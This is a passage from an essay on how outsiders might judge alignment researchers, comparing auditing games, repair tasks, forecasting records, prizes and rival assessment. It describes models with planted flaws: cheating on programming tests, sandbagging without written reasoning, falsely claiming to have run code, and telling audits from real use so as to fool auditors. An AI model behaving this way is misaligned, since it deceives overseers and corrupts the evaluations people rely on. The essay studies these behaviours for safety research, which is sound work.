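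Some of the agent's failures help show what the test measures. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool pointed to features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but thinking of the right one is hard. A person who thinks of the right hypothesis in an auditing game has shown something close to the ability Yudkowsky wants, which is to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out. But if the person used agents, an employer would again need to find out who thought of the hypothesis.

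### Does a planted flaw resemble a real one?

Researchers disagree about whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find than flaws that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues think theirs may be easier, because training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of it. Taylor and colleagues think theirs may be harder, because a model that has learned directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about it in writing, so auditors can't catch it by reading its reasoning. But they add that a real sandbagger might adapt to the auditors' methods, which would make it harder to catch than theirs. An outsider therefore can't infer from auditing scores how often an auditor would catch a real flaw, though the scores may still help rank auditors.

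The answer key can also be unreliable. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 models from the *AuditBench* collection in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* and found that only seven clearly showed the flaw they were supposed to have. An auditor who reported no flaw in one of the other six would have lost the game, even though that report might have been correct.

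Kane and colleagues also tested their auditing method on behaviour that nobody had planted. The method briefly trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, while letting only a small share of its parameters change. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up faster. The Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. In a large search, other researchers had found prompts that triggered this, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues let 5% of the trainable parameters change, the model made false claims about running code 64% as strongly as when all of them could change. For anger and drugs, the figure was zero.

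This is closer to a real audit, but the answer key is weaker because it contains only what an earlier search found. The auditor also has to suspect the right behaviour before testing for it.

A model that can tell an audit from ordinary use may fool even a good auditor. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures how hard Petri's transcripts are to distinguish from real ones. Giving Petri real instructions, tools and code raised the score from 4.6% to 32.8%.

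### Repairing a known fault

Alignment competence includes fixing flaws as well as finding them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner came close to giving experienced researchers a work sample in fixing flaws. They chose ten faults found in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, and paid 28 researchers to spend up to eight hours proposing a training method for one of these faults. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and all had written a paper on at least one of the faults.

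Chen and colleagues carried out the 30 proposals, which covered seven of the faults, and scored each on several public benchmarks. They gave no credit to methods that damaged a model's general ability. For three of the seven faults, no human proposal scored above zero. AI agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, but only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the results, so the low scores are weak evidence about the researchers' ability. A fair hiring test would have to let candidates revise their methods too.

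The obvious way to game such a test is to train the model for the benchmark. Chen and colleagues found that improving a model on one benchmark alone did not make it better in general, so they used several and kept another hidden. An employer could do the same. The result would be easy for an outsider to understand but would cover only faults that people already know how to measure.

This kind of test could also help calculate the correlation that nobody has calculated yet. Jailbreaks and deception were both on the list, with the same budget and scoring. If several hundred researchers proposed methods for both, an outsider could see whether those who did well on jailbreaks also did well on deception. Thirty proposals, nearly all from different people, are far too few to show this.

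### Forecasts that people can score

A record of clear forecasts would let outsiders check a researcher's judgement without understanding the research. The long debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson shows how difficult this can be. From 2008 they argued about "FOOM", the idea that an AI could improve itself so quickly that within weeks or hours it would be far more capable than anything else in the world. The 2023 essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searches about 700 pages of the debate for predictions that later events had tested, and scores them by whose view would have made those events less surprising.

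Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a project to build AI by entering millions of facts by hand, which he thought was hopeless and Hanson thought was promising. He also did better in expecting AI to arrive before computer copies of human brains, though both men were so unsure that this counts for little. Hanson did better on whether AI systems would easily share what they had learned, whether an improvement to one would help others, and how much computing power would matter. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human's.

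Other predictions were too vague to score with confidence. Hanson thought AI would need the knowledge that humans had accumulated, while Yudkowsky thought the right design could do without most of it. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky said this supported his view. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which supports Hanson's. The score depends on which kind of AI one considers more important. Yudkowsky has also said that he argued in the debate that simple designs would work well across many subjects, but the essay found no clear statement of this in the text.

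The essay concludes that Hanson probably did a little better, but accepts that someone could reasonably call it a tie or a clear win for Hanson. One reader thought the essay had interpreted Hanson's predictions in ways he would not have accepted. Another distinguished forecasters from astrologers, whose skill lies in writing things that people will later read as correct. A researcher can game a forecasting record similarly, by making vague claims and explaining afterwards what they meant. The essay advises ignoring people who boast of a great record without pointing to specific predictions.

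A tournament avoids most of this vagueness by fixing the questions in advance and asking for probabilities. One such tournament in 2022 included 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Participants' accuracy barely correlated with how likely they thought various long-term catastrophes were.

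The accurate forecasters didn't share a distinctive view of those risks, so an outsider can't settle the dispute by siding with them, though they may still be better than others at judging the risks. Individually, the participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends, and one commenter on *Evaluating expertise* lists beating such a rule as a basic sign of an expert. Many of the questions were about climate technology or weapons, not AI. A good forecasting record is some evidence of sound judgement, but little evidence that someone could find or fix a flaw in a model.

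### Paying for work after it proves good

Funders could also put off the judgement by credibly promising large payments for alignment work that turns out to be good, as Yudkowsky suggests in item 40 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. Others could then pay researchers in advance if they expected them to produce such work.

This has happened on a small scale. Open Philanthropy paid the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its report on the 2022 tournament, which Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded. Open Philanthropy considered the results the best recent challenge to its own view of AI. The decision was fairly easy because a funder can tell when something has challenged its opinions, but it is much harder to judge whether a theory would make a superintelligence safe.

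In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney argues that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner but anyone can verify a solution. He thinks the second condition fails for alignment, because nobody can describe a solution in enough detail to write the rules. A panel of experts could decide instead, but researchers might then aim to please the panel. They might also keep useful early results to themselves for fear of helping a competitor.

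Yudkowsky's suggestion is also hard to reconcile with his claim that the field can't recognise real progress. If that is true, a jury drawn from the field next year would choose no better than a funder today. Waiting longer would help if later AI systems showed which ideas worked. But if the first real test of an idea is a superintelligence and the idea fails, people may not survive to judge the entries. Delaney suggests that advanced AI could help to judge them, which would save a lot of expert time. The jury would then have to trust that AI to judge alignment work honestly.

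A commenter on Delaney's essay proposes using many juries. For each year's work, a new jury would give a $10 million award in each of the following ten years. Covering ten years of work would take 100 awards and cost $1 billion. Outsiders could then see whether a piece of work kept its reputation or only impressed the first jury. This would be a far better record than a single prize, but it would take a decade to build.

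Most funders can't wait that long. For its Alignment Project, UK AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants. Among other things, it had to assess each team's capability before seeing any of the work it was paying for.

### What an opponent's praise is worth

An outsider who wants a judgement now can ask other researchers, and should pay particular attention to those who disagree with the researcher being judged. Goldman's method for weighing agreement shows why. Suppose a close ally would praise a researcher's work 90% of the time if it were good and 60% of the time if it were bad. The ally's praise multiplies the odds that the work is good by only 1.5. If an opponent would praise good work 40% of the time and bad work 5% of the time, the opponent's praise multiplies the odds by eight.

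Criticism, by contrast, is stronger evidence when it comes from an ally. With the same invented numbers, an ally's failure to praise the work divides the odds by four, whereas an opponent's divides them by only about 1.6. An outsider should therefore pay attention to praise from opponents and to its absence from allies.

Alignment has rival schools that could provide such judgements. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Paul Christiano as the leading defender of the view that AI will transform the world gradually, while Yudkowsky expects a much more sudden change. An employer could ask a researcher from each school to name the best recent work by the other school, and neither would have to give up their own view.

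A test is much less useful if only one school of thought can grade it. In item 41 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says a core alignment researcher is someone who could have written the document without prompting. Only people who already accept his reasoning would use this standard. Publishing the document also spoiled the test, much as learning the answer spoils an auditing game.

Opponents can still make the same mistake. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. The two groups disagreed about AI progress in general, but both thought this result unlikely, and an outsider who relied on their agreement would have been badly surprised. Opponents may also trade praise, or agree only on work too cautious to offend anyone.

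### How the tests compare

The table compares these tests with a record of defending models against jailbreaks. The last column is a judgement about what each test involves, since nobody has measured how well any of them predicts success in alignment work.

| Test | What it measures | Who can read the result | How people can game it | How near it is to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-defence record | Stopping attackers from getting forbidden answers | Outsiders can read the score but need experts to judge the attacks | Test against weak attacks, or refuse too many requests | Near for misuse of today's models, far for a model's own goals |
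| Auditing game | Finding a hidden flaw | Anyone, if the answer key is right | Accuse every model, or learn which flaws people usually plant | Near, if real flaws resemble planted ones |
| Scored repair task | Reducing a known fault | Anyone, if there is a hidden test | Train the model for the benchmark | Near for faults that people can already measure |
| Forecasting record | Judgement about future events | Anyone, if the forecasts were precise | Make vague or easy forecasts | Far, unless the questions are about alignment |
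| Payment afterwards | How later judges value the work | Anyone can see who won but has to trust the judges | Please the judges | Potentially very near, but years late |
| Assessment by rivals | Whether the work impresses people who disagree with its author | Anyone who knows which school each judge belongs to | Trade praise, or avoid controversial work | Can cover superintelligence, but only as opinion |

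Some of these tests could work better together. Researchers who expect models to hide dangerous goals could plant the flaws in an auditing game, and researchers who think such goals are easy to detect could do the auditing. An outsider could read the score without understanding either side's theory. But the two sides would first have to agree that the planted flaws were a fair stand-in for the real danger, and they may disagree about exactly that.
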